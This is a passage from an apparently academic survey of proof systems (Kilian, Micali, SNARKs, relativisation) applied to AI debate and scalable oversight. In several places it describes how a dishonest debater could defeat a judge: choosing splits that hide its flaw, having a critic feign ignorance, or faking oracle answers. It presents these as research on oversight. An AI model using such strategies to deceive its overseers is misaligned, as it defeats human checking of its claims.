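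It is difficult to credit $B$ with this ability only where $B$ has it. If $B$ finds no flaw among the lemmas, the argument is probably sound, but if it finds none among the intervals for RSA-2048, the judge has learned almost nothing. $A$ chooses the splits and will prefer those in which $B$ can't find the flaw, while a dishonest $B$ could claim not to understand an argument that it does understand. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish the two situations. She added that even such a protocol would not bring out everything a model knows, because a model may know things for which it has no argument that people can understand.

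The second suggestion is to drop the black-box assumption. A classical theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a judge can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover, but its proof relies on access to the inner workings of the computation. Li and colleagues think such access is implausible for human judgement, since it would require something like reading the code that produces the judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

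*How to Avoid Debate* gives an example in which the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The lower bound works by changing a few of the oracle's answers and keeping the rest. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, just as two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so a liar can't confine the changes to a few places. Human judgement is unlikely to be so regular, but people's answers to related questions are often linked. If someone who distrusts a data set in one paper will also distrust it in thirty others, a liar can't hide that weakness in a single leaf.

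## Proofs that are sound only against bounded liars

Refereed delegation is safe only as long as the lying server can't find a hash collision. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied guarantees of this kind, which hold only against liars with limited computation.

### Proofs and argument systems

In an interactive proof, a single prover exchanges messages with an efficient verifier, who may toss coins, and tries to convince it that $x \in L$. There is no critic. Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues, in *On the Security of Succinct Arguments from Vector Commitments*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. In a proof, if $x \notin L$, then for some small $\epsilon$

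$$\forall P^*:\; \Pr[P^* \text{ convinces the verifier}] \le \epsilon.$$

In an argument system, the same bound holds only for provers with limited computation:

$$\forall\,\text{efficient } P^*:\; \Pr[P^* \text{ convinces the verifier}] \le \epsilon.$$

In a proof system, a liar can convince the verifier of a false claim only by luck, however much computing power it has. In an argument system, there may be a strategy for doing this that always works, as long as no efficient liar can carry it out.

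Cryptographers usually just say "argument", but the full name avoids confusion with the arguments that debaters make. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, explain the term and strongly object to the name "pseudo-proof", which others had used. Their definition is broader than the one above because it covers any protocol where the verifier's trust depends on an assumption, for example that two provers can't communicate.

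### A commitment with two openings

In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) designed such protocols to let a prover, Peggy, convince a verifier, Vic, that she has a solution without revealing it. Suppose she knows values that make a logical formula true. In each round, she scrambles the truth table of every gate in a circuit for the formula and commits to the entries, fixing them without showing them. Vic then asks her either to open everything, which shows that the tables are genuine, or to open only the row in each table that her values use. If Peggy has no such values, she can't satisfy both requests, so Vic has at least a 50% chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of surviving 40 rounds is at most about one in a trillion.

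This works only if Peggy can't change an entry after hearing Vic's request. One of their commitment schemes relies on the difficulty of factoring. In a small example, Vic chooses $n = 91$ and keeps its factors secret. He also picks 11, squares it, and announces the remainder after division by 91, which is 30. To commit to a bit, Peggy picks a secret number $y$. She sends the remainder of $y^2$ for a 0, or of $30y^2$ for a 1, and later opens the commitment by revealing $y$.

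Suppose Peggy sends 25. She can open it as a 0 by revealing 5, because $5^2 = 25$. Revealing 17 would also open it as a 1, because $30 \times 17^2 = 8{,}670$, which leaves a remainder of 25. Every commitment has openings of both kinds, so Vic learns nothing about Peggy's bit from seeing 25.

Yet Peggy can't use the second opening, because she can't find it. If she knew both 5 and 17, she could compute 11, Vic's secret square root of 30, since $17 \times 11$ leaves a remainder of 5. For a large $n$, computing such roots is as hard as factoring $n$. Brassard and colleagues conclude that if Peggy convinces Vic that she has proved a theorem, then she has either a proof or "hot results on integer factoring".

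She also has to get those results in time, because she can't go back and change what she told Vic. An algorithm that took two weeks to factor $n$ would be useless to her if the protocol ended within minutes.

### Why a short proof needs a bounded liar

Argument systems can also be much shorter than proofs. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues cite a result that limits how few bits an interactive proof can exchange. If the prover and verifier exchange $c$ bits in total, someone could check the claim without a prover by going through roughly $2^c$ possible conversations. A peaceful seating plan for 200 wedding guests in three rooms takes about 317 bits to write down. If 40 bits of conversation could always prove that such a plan exists, a computer could determine whether one exists by going through about a trillion conversations. Theorists don't expect NP-complete problems to have such shortcuts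 in general.

The limit doesn't apply to argument systems. Searching every conversation amounts to acting as a prover with unlimited computing power, and such a prover can also find convincing conversations for false claims, so the search would not reveal whether the claim was true.

### Proofs that expose their own errors

The best-known short argument system starts with a probabilistically checkable proof, a way of rewriting a witness so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few random positions. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, describes what such an encoding guarantees:

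- If the claim is true, the prover can efficiently turn a witness into a longer string that the verifier always accepts.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every string with probability at least $\frac{1}{2}$, whatever the prover writes.

The string is polynomially longer than the witness, and the number of positions the verifier reads is polylogarithmic in the string's length.

The encoding has to make a small error show up in many places. A simple code illustrates how this is possible. Suppose three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, record the results of three software tests. Instead of the bits alone, the prover writes down whether the number of passes is odd (1) or even (0) for every group of tests:

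| Record | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a,b$ | $a,c$ | $b,c$ | $a,b,c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test $b$ failed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test $b$ passed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two records differ in one bit out of three, but their encodings differ in four entries out of seven. The encodings of any two different records differ in more than half of their entries, however long the records are. This code is far too long for real use, since a 100-bit record would need about $10^{30}$ entries. A liar could also write a list that doesn't encode any record. A probabilistically checkable proof must deal with both problems and also let the verifier test whether the encoded record follows the rules of the computation.

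The encoding doesn't yet save the verifier time. If the prover sends the whole string, receiving it takes longer than receiving the original witness. Micali points out that if the prover instead keeps the string and answers questions about single positions, a dishonest prover can cheat with certainty by making up answers that pass the test. Debaters asked about a huge seating plan could also make up answers, and cross-examination prevented this by questioning saved copies of them.

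### Kilian's protocol

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, removed this freedom with a hash tree. Leaving out the parts that keep the witness secret, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a collision-resistant hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover encodes its witness as a probabilistically checkable proof, builds a hash tree over the string, and sends the root.
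3. The verifier tosses coins to decide which positions to read, and sends the list.
4. The prover sends the bits at those positions, each with the hashes that link it to the root.
5. The verifier checks every bit against the root and then applies the test. It accepts only if everything passes.

Suppose the encoded proof is $2^{40}$ bits long, or about 137 gigabytes, and the verifier reads 1,000 of those bits. The prover sends each of the 1,000 bits with 40 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,280 bytes of hashes per bit, for a total of about 1.3 megabytes.

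Step 2 must come before step 3, because a prover who knew the positions in advance could put suitable bits there, fill the rest of the string with anything, and pass every time.

To see why a successful cheat needs a collision, imagine saving a copy of the dishonest prover just after it has sent the root. Ask the copy for one set of positions, restore it, ask for another set, and continue in this way. Two things can happen:

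- The answers always agree with one another. Then they come from one fixed string, and since the claim is false, the test rejects that string at least half the time.
- The prover at some point gives both a 0 and a 1 for the same position, and both pass the check against the root. As in refereed delegation, the two answers together reveal a hash collision.

So a prover who cheats noticeably more than half the time must sometimes give contradictory answers. An efficient procedure could then extract a collision from such a prover, which contradicts the assumption about the hash function. The copies are needed only for this reasoning. In the protocol itself, the verifier talks to the prover once.

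Repeating the test reduces the error only up to a point. *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP* (Damgård and Pfitzmann, 1997) explains that the error of a proof falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, while an argument system may use the same instance of a hard problem every time. With 40 independent tests, a false string passes about once in a trillion attempts. But if the liar has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a useful collision, its chance of cheating successfully can stay near one in a billion however often the verifier repeats the test.

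### Micali's version without a conversation

Kilian's verifier only chooses random values and checks the answers, so Micali replaced its choices with a public function. The prover builds the tree as before, then feeds the claim and the root into this function, whose random-looking output determines which positions to open. The prover publishes the root, the bits at those positions and their hashes, and anyone can check them later without contacting the prover.

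A liar can now try strings in private until the function picks positions that don't reveal the lie. If a false string passes with probability at most $2^{-k}$, the liar needs about $2^k$ attempts. That is about a trillion for $k = 40$, which a determined liar could manage, and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for $k = 128$. In Kilian's version, the liar gets only one attempt per conversation, so 40 tests may be enough.

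Convincing false proofs almost certainly exist even with $k = 128$, because a liar could commit to far more than $2^{128}$ different strings. A reader should therefore trust a convincing proof because they believe nobody had the resources to find a false one. Micali imagines finding a convincing proof in a pattern of sand on a beach. One could treat the universe as a computer that has been running for billions of years and still trust the pattern, provided $k$ was large enough that this computer could not have found a false proof.

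Micali's security theorem assumes a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can predict. Real systems use a hash function instead, which requires the further assumption that the substitution is safe.

### What people use them for

The descendants of these constructions are called SNARKs, short for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check, and "of knowledge" means that a successful prover must have a witness. *How to Avoid Debate* describes them as already in wide use. Some cryptocurrencies use them to show that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom, or how much. Optimism and Base are adopting cryptographic proofs for a different purpose, so that Ethereum doesn't have to rerun long computations.

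Researchers have also applied such techniques to machine learning. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists systems that prove what a neural network computed, from image classifiers to large language models, and others that prove how a developer trained a model. One, ZkAudit, lets an auditor check a private model and its training data against a fixed criterion, and another, OATH, certifies that a model's decisions meet a formal definition of fairness. In all of these systems, the criterion is an ordinary computation.

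### Whose limits protect whom

In the table, the honest prover defends a true claim, the liar defends a false one, and the critic is an honest opponent of the liar.

| | Honest prover | Liar | Critic | Verifier or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | may be unbounded | unbounded | none | bounded |
| Argument system | bounded | bounded | none | bounded |
| Debate as defined in 2018 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | bounded |
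| Doubly-efficient debate | bounded | unbounded | bounded | bounded |
| Recursive debate between trained AI systems | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded |

The liar has limited computing power both in an argument system and in a recursive debate between trained systems. But the verifier in an argument system is safe because the liar can't solve a hard problem, while an obfuscated argument succeeds because the critic can't solve one. The hard problem can be the same in both cases. If Vic used RSA-2048 for his commitments, Peggy would have to factor it to open one both ways. In the recursive debate about its possible factors, $B$ would have to factor it to find the flaw.

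It matters who chooses the problem. In Kilian's protocol, the verifier chooses it by picking the hash function, and neither the verifier nor an honest prover ever has to find a collision. In a recursive debate, the liar chooses the problem by picking the subclaims.

Limiting $A$'s computing power further would not solve this, because $A$ needs very little of it to write down a list of intervals. A hard problem can constrain a liar only if the rules require the liar to solve it.

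Limiting computation also expands what the verifier can learn in these proofs, but reduces it in debate. In what Micali describes as an apparent paradox, an unbounded prover can convince an efficient verifier of the answers only to PSPACE problems, while a suitably bounded prover can cover EXPTIME, the problems that take at most exponential time to solve. (The honest prover may then need exponential time too, but finding a collision must take much longer.) The limits help because they leave the prover fewer ways to cheat. In debate, limiting both sides to polynomial time reduces the problems the verifier can decide from PSPACE to MA, because the limit also applies to the honest debaters.

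### Making one false step visible everywhere

Kilian's verifier needs no critic because the proof is encoded in a probabilistically checkable form. In the earlier tree, with one false leaf among 15,625, checking a random leaf almost always misses the flaw. If the argument were an ordinary computation and $A$ had to encode it as a probabilistically checkable proof, each test would reject with probability at least $\frac{1}{2}$, and 20 independent tests would all miss the lie with probability below one in a million.

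The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues has a good chance of catching an error only because it rejects arguments that a few errors could overturn. The encoding gives a good chance even for fragile arguments, such as long mathematical proofs, because the effect of a false lemma cannot be confined to a single position in any encoded string. The verifier learns that the argument fails without learning which lemma is false, so nobody has to solve the search problem that the critic cannot solve in debate.

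As in doubly-efficient debate, the prover has to write out the complete argument first. The encoding also needs an explicit rule for checking every step, which human judgement doesn't provide.

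## Human judgement as a black box in proof systems

A probabilistically checkable proof exposes a false step without anyone having to find it, but someone must first write every step as code. Most of a program for checking contracts is easy to write because it only goes through the passages and combines the verdicts. The instruction "ask a lawyer whether this passage is correct" is difficult to write because nobody has code that reproduces the lawyer's judgement.

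Cryptographers have a milder version of this problem. Many of their proof systems are secure in a model where everyone can query a truly random function. Some applications need proofs about the checking of earlier proofs, which includes queries to the function. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner explain in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* that these applications have to replace the random function with a real hash function and use its code, which is possible because that code is public.

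A developer could try the same with a neural network trained to predict the lawyer's answers. The network has code, so a prover could show that it approves every passage. But the proof would only be about the network. A contract written to exploit one of the network's mistakes would have an equally valid proof.

### Theorems that survive a black box

A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party may query the same black box. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE does. In the three-variable debate, $A$ set $u$, $B$ set $v$, and $A$ set $w$. Suppose each variable now switches an option in a program on or off, and the judge replaces the last bracket by asking a person whether users would understand the resulting menu. $A$ can still force a win exactly when

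$$\exists u\;\forall v\;\exists w:\quad (u \lor v)\land(v \lor w)\land O(u,v,w),$$

because the proof never used what was inside the brackets.

The proof of IP = PSPACE, the theorem about a single prover and no critic, uses the condition's logical formula. The verifier first turns this formula into a polynomial. "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. The polynomial agrees with the condition when every variable is 0 or 1, but it also has values at other numbers.

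For example, suppose the prover claims that four of the eight settings satisfy the original three-variable condition, when only three do. The verifier asks for a formula that gives the number of suitable settings of $v$ and $w$ for each $u$. The true formula is $1+u$, since one setting works when $u=0$ and two work when $u=1$. To reach a total of four, the prover has to give a different formula, such as the constant 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so they almost certainly differ at a random $u$ from a large range. If the verifier picks $u=10$, the prover has to defend the value 2 when the true value is 11. They then do the same for $v$ and $w$, after which the verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial at one point, such as $u=10$, $v=7$, $w=30$. The full theorem extends this method from counting to alternating quantifiers.

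If the last bracket is a human judgement, the verifier now has to ask whether users would understand a menu with the first option set to 10 and the second to 7. The options can only be on or off, so the question has no answer. The verifier could calculate a suitable value from a person's answers about the real menus, but it would need answers about all eight, or about $10^{30}$ menus if there were 100 options.

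Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, cite two results from 1994 showing that this difficulty is not just a weakness of the known proofs. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which the black box is a random function. Chang and co-authors proved that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when the oracle is random. Fortnow constructed an oracle $O$ for which the PCP theorem, the basis of probabilistically checkable proofs, fails. For any fixed power $n^k$, some problem in $\mathrm{NP}^O$ has no proof that an efficient verifier can check by reading $n^k$ bits, whereas a constant number of bits is enough for NP problems without an oracle.

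*How to Avoid Debate* quotes a 2025 conclusion from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI): "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is a rule of thumb for protocols with human verifiers, so it doesn't apply to machine-checked mathematics, for example. It is also only a minimum requirement, since the 2018 debate theorem meets it but still needs debaters who can search $10^{30}$ cases.

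### Why one prover can't shorten a fragile check

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that a single prover can't save the verifier many oracle queries in general. With a random oracle, for any time limit $t$, there are problems that a program can solve in $t$ steps but that require the verifier to make a number of queries proportional to $t$, about as many as it would need to run the program itself. This remains true if the prover and verifier exchange many long messages, and even if the verifier only has to resist dishonest provers with limited computing power. For claims with a witness, the prover's messages also have to be about as long as the witness in the worst case.

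Suppose a contract has a million passages and the program accepts it only if a lawyer would approve every one. A verifier asks the lawyer about 1,000 passages and accepts when the lawyer approves them all. If the lawyer would reject one passage, a dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program and feed it a "yes" whenever it consults the lawyer about that passage. The verifier then receives the same messages as it would for a good contract, and can tell the two apart only if it asks the lawyer about the bad passage. If that passage is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that the verifier asks about it is at most 0.1%. To accept every good contract and reject a bad one two times out of three, the verifier would need to ask at least 666,667 questions.

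This resembles the $\rho^d$ lower bound of Li and colleagues, where a few changed answers also reversed the result. It also explains why cryptography doesn't help. The liar never has to find a hash collision and does no more work than an honest prover.

A debate avoids the problem because $B$ can predict the lawyer's answers to all million questions and name the bad passage. The judge then asks about that passage.

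### One prover and a robust computation

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and point out that both models also need the right incentives. So they look for conditions under which a single prover is enough.

The first condition is that the program tolerates some wrong answers. A program is $\epsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. One wrong answer may change what the program asks next. The definition allows this, and counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the program actually asked.

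For liars with limited computing power, the protocol is short:

1. The prover runs the program, lists every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that, given these answers, the program asks these questions and accepts. This step uses only the program's code, so it doesn't involve a person.
3. The verifier picks $2/\epsilon$ random entries, and the prover opens them.
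4. The verifier puts those questions to a person and rejects if any answer differs.

If at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the result is still right. If more are wrong, the random entries will probably include one of them. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the verifier asks 200 questions, and a list with more than 1% wrong answers passes with probability below 14%. With 1,000 questions, this bound falls to about 1 in 23,000.

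The paper has four protocols. In the table, the error probability is $2^{-\sigma}$, $D$ is the depth of the circuit that represents the program, and $k$ is the number of levels of questions, where a question may depend only on answers from earlier levels. $\tilde O$ leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Liar | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | unbounded | $O(\sigma/\epsilon)$ | $\tilde O(D)$ |
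| $\epsilon$-robust, $k$ levels of questions | unbounded | $\tilde O(\sigma k/\epsilon)$ | $\tilde O(kD)$ |
| $\epsilon$-robust, any questions | bounded | $O(1/\epsilon)$ | $O(1)$ |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | bounded | 1 | $\tilde O(1)$ |

The first two can't rely on hashes, because an unbounded liar could find collisions. They use proofs in which the verifier samples a long list and only has to reject lists that are far from every valid one. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a liar could switch between several nearly identical lists, so the prover first has to send checksums that single out one of them. The messages are longer than in the hash-based version, and their length grows with $\epsilon$ times the total number of questions.

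The proof assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. As in the sampling protocol, occasional mismatches can defeat an honest prover. A prover that predicts people's answers correctly 99% of the time has an 87% chance of getting at least one of 200 questions wrong. A more lenient verifier could accept a few mismatches, but would have to ask more questions.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces random human error, but it doesn't make the contract check robust. With five people per passage, there are five million answers, and changing three of them reverses the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the whole contract. The fraction of answers that must change falls from one in a million to 0.6 in a million.

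The protocols also don't test whether the program is robust. If the verifier wrongly believes that the contract check tolerates 1% errors, a liar with one bad passage will pass the 200 random checks 99.98% of the time. Debates that require stability fail more safely. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate gives no answer where stability fails.

### How tolerance relates to stability

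The two conditions are closely related. Suppose a program asks $\ell$ questions and is $\epsilon$-robust. Any set of answers whose reversal changes the output must then have more than $\epsilon\ell$ members. Give every answer the weight $1/(\epsilon\ell)$. Each such set has a total weight above 1, so these weights satisfy the dual program for fractional block sensitivity. All $\ell$ weights together add up to $1/\epsilon$, and therefore

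$$\rho \le \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\rho$ describes the whole program as a single function of the oracle's answers. Li and colleagues give this argument in a footnote and describe robustness as the case where all the weights are equal.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a new version of a program counts as faster if the timing tool is accurate and at least 500 of 999 benchmarks show an improvement. $A$ claims that the tool is accurate and every benchmark improved. The best weights are 1 for the tool and $\frac{1}{500}$ for each benchmark, so $\rho$ is about 3. But a wrong answer about the tool is enough to reverse the result, so the claim tolerates less than one error in 1,000. A verifier who picks questions uniformly at random would check the tool about once in 1,000 draws, while one who picks them in proportion to their weights would check it about once in three.

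The gap is smaller when all the evidence is similarly important. In the earlier tree of width 99 and depth 3, with two thirds of the subclaims true at every split, a liar has to change at least 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves. A verifier that samples leaves uniformly at random needs 908 questions to catch this with 99% probability, compared with 293 in the sampling protocol. The single prover also has to answer the whole tree, whereas $A$ does not in the sampling protocol.

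Neither approach is a special case of the other. The single-prover protocols need a complete program before they start, whereas in the sampling protocol the parties agree beforehand only on how to combine subclaims, and $A$ makes up the subclaims as it goes along. Chen, Kalai and Xi list the case where the verifier has no description of the computation as an open problem. This case includes tasks that people don't know how to do, which are one of the main reasons for wanting debate.

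### Oracles with algebraic structure

The other way to manage with one prover is to assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The program can then be fragile. In a simple example, the oracle squares numbers, and the program asks about 2, 3 and 4. The prover commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers:

$$G(z) = z+1, \qquad F(z) = (z+1)^2.$$

At $z = 1, 2, 3$ these give the three questions and the answers 4, 9 and 16. Suppose the prover wants to change the last answer to 17. $F$ can have degree at most 2, and the only such polynomial through 4, 9 and 17 equals 157 at $z = 10$. If the verifier picks $z = 10$ after the commitment, the prover has to reveal 11 for the question and 157 for the answer. The verifier asks the oracle about 11, gets 121, and rejects. One query is enough because a false answer at one point changes the polynomial almost everywhere.

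But the program never asked about 11, which is only a point on the polynomial. The oracle has to answer such questions, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and a person can't. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, so their protocol could apply to a computation that looks things up in one. Someone with the whole database would still have to calculate the extra answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

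### What an efficient critic adds

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa and colleagues study privacy and also show how to turn a debate into a protocol with one prover. They ask, for example, whether a company can prove that it has a molecule that passes every laboratory test while keeping the molecule secret. With one prover, this is impossible in general, even if the verifier works much longer than it would take to check the molecule directly. A liar could pick a molecule at random and run the honest prover's program, pretending that every test had succeeded. The verifier could catch the lie only by sending that molecule to the laboratory, so the program's messages must reveal the molecule, even when the prover is honest.

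Adding a second debater doesn't make a private protocol possible. If both debaters knew the molecule, a dishonest one could reveal it to the judge, so we assume that only $A$ knows it. A verifier can then run the honest $B$ and the judge's procedure itself while exchanging messages with $A$. It still accepts true claims, because the honest $A$ beats every opponent, and rejects false ones, because this $B$ is honest. It also learns exactly what $B$ and the judge would have learned. A private debate would therefore give a private protocol with one prover, which can't exist.

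The same construction works without any secret. The new verifier runs only the honest $B$'s strategy, whereas the judge in the earlier simulation ran both honest strategies. If the honest $B$ runs in polynomial time, so does the new verifier. A second debater therefore can't extend what a verifier can establish, provided the verifier has enough compute to do $B$'s work.

However, a second prover can greatly reduce the verifier's work. For the million-passage contract, the combined verifier makes all of $B$'s queries, about a million, while the judge in a debate makes one. That query is the only one that takes a person's time. So the construction is consistent with the impossibility result, and Chiesa and colleagues conclude that the second prover still makes efficient checking possible.

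The value of this saving depends on $B$. The judge's question can correct a false alarm about a good contract, but if $B$ misses a bad passage or stays silent about it, the judge doesn't ask about that passage. The assumption of an honest critic therefore matters a great deal for fragile arguments.

Stable arguments don't need that assumption. In the sampling protocol, a judge who can calculate the weights could draw the subclaims without $B$, with the same guarantee. For these arguments, a second debater helps only if it can do better than the random draw, for example by recognising a false lemma.

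Chiesa and colleagues also offer an alternative in which the oracle digitally signs every answer, and the prover shows that it has a signed record that leads the program to accept. This needs neither an honest critic nor a robust program. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so the usual cryptographic proofs apply, and the verifier doesn't have to query the oracle. To pretend that the lawyer had said "yes", a liar would have to forge a signature.

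But the lawyer would have to judge and sign all million passages. This could be worthwhile for a medical assessment that many employers want to check, or for a database running on trusted hardware. It doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid paying for those judgements on every training example.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates the choice of proof system from the design of the program whose output the proof system checks. The program's design covers whether it uses counterarguments, when it consults people, and how the judges are trained. A single prover could therefore defend the output of a program that itself contains arguments and counterarguments.
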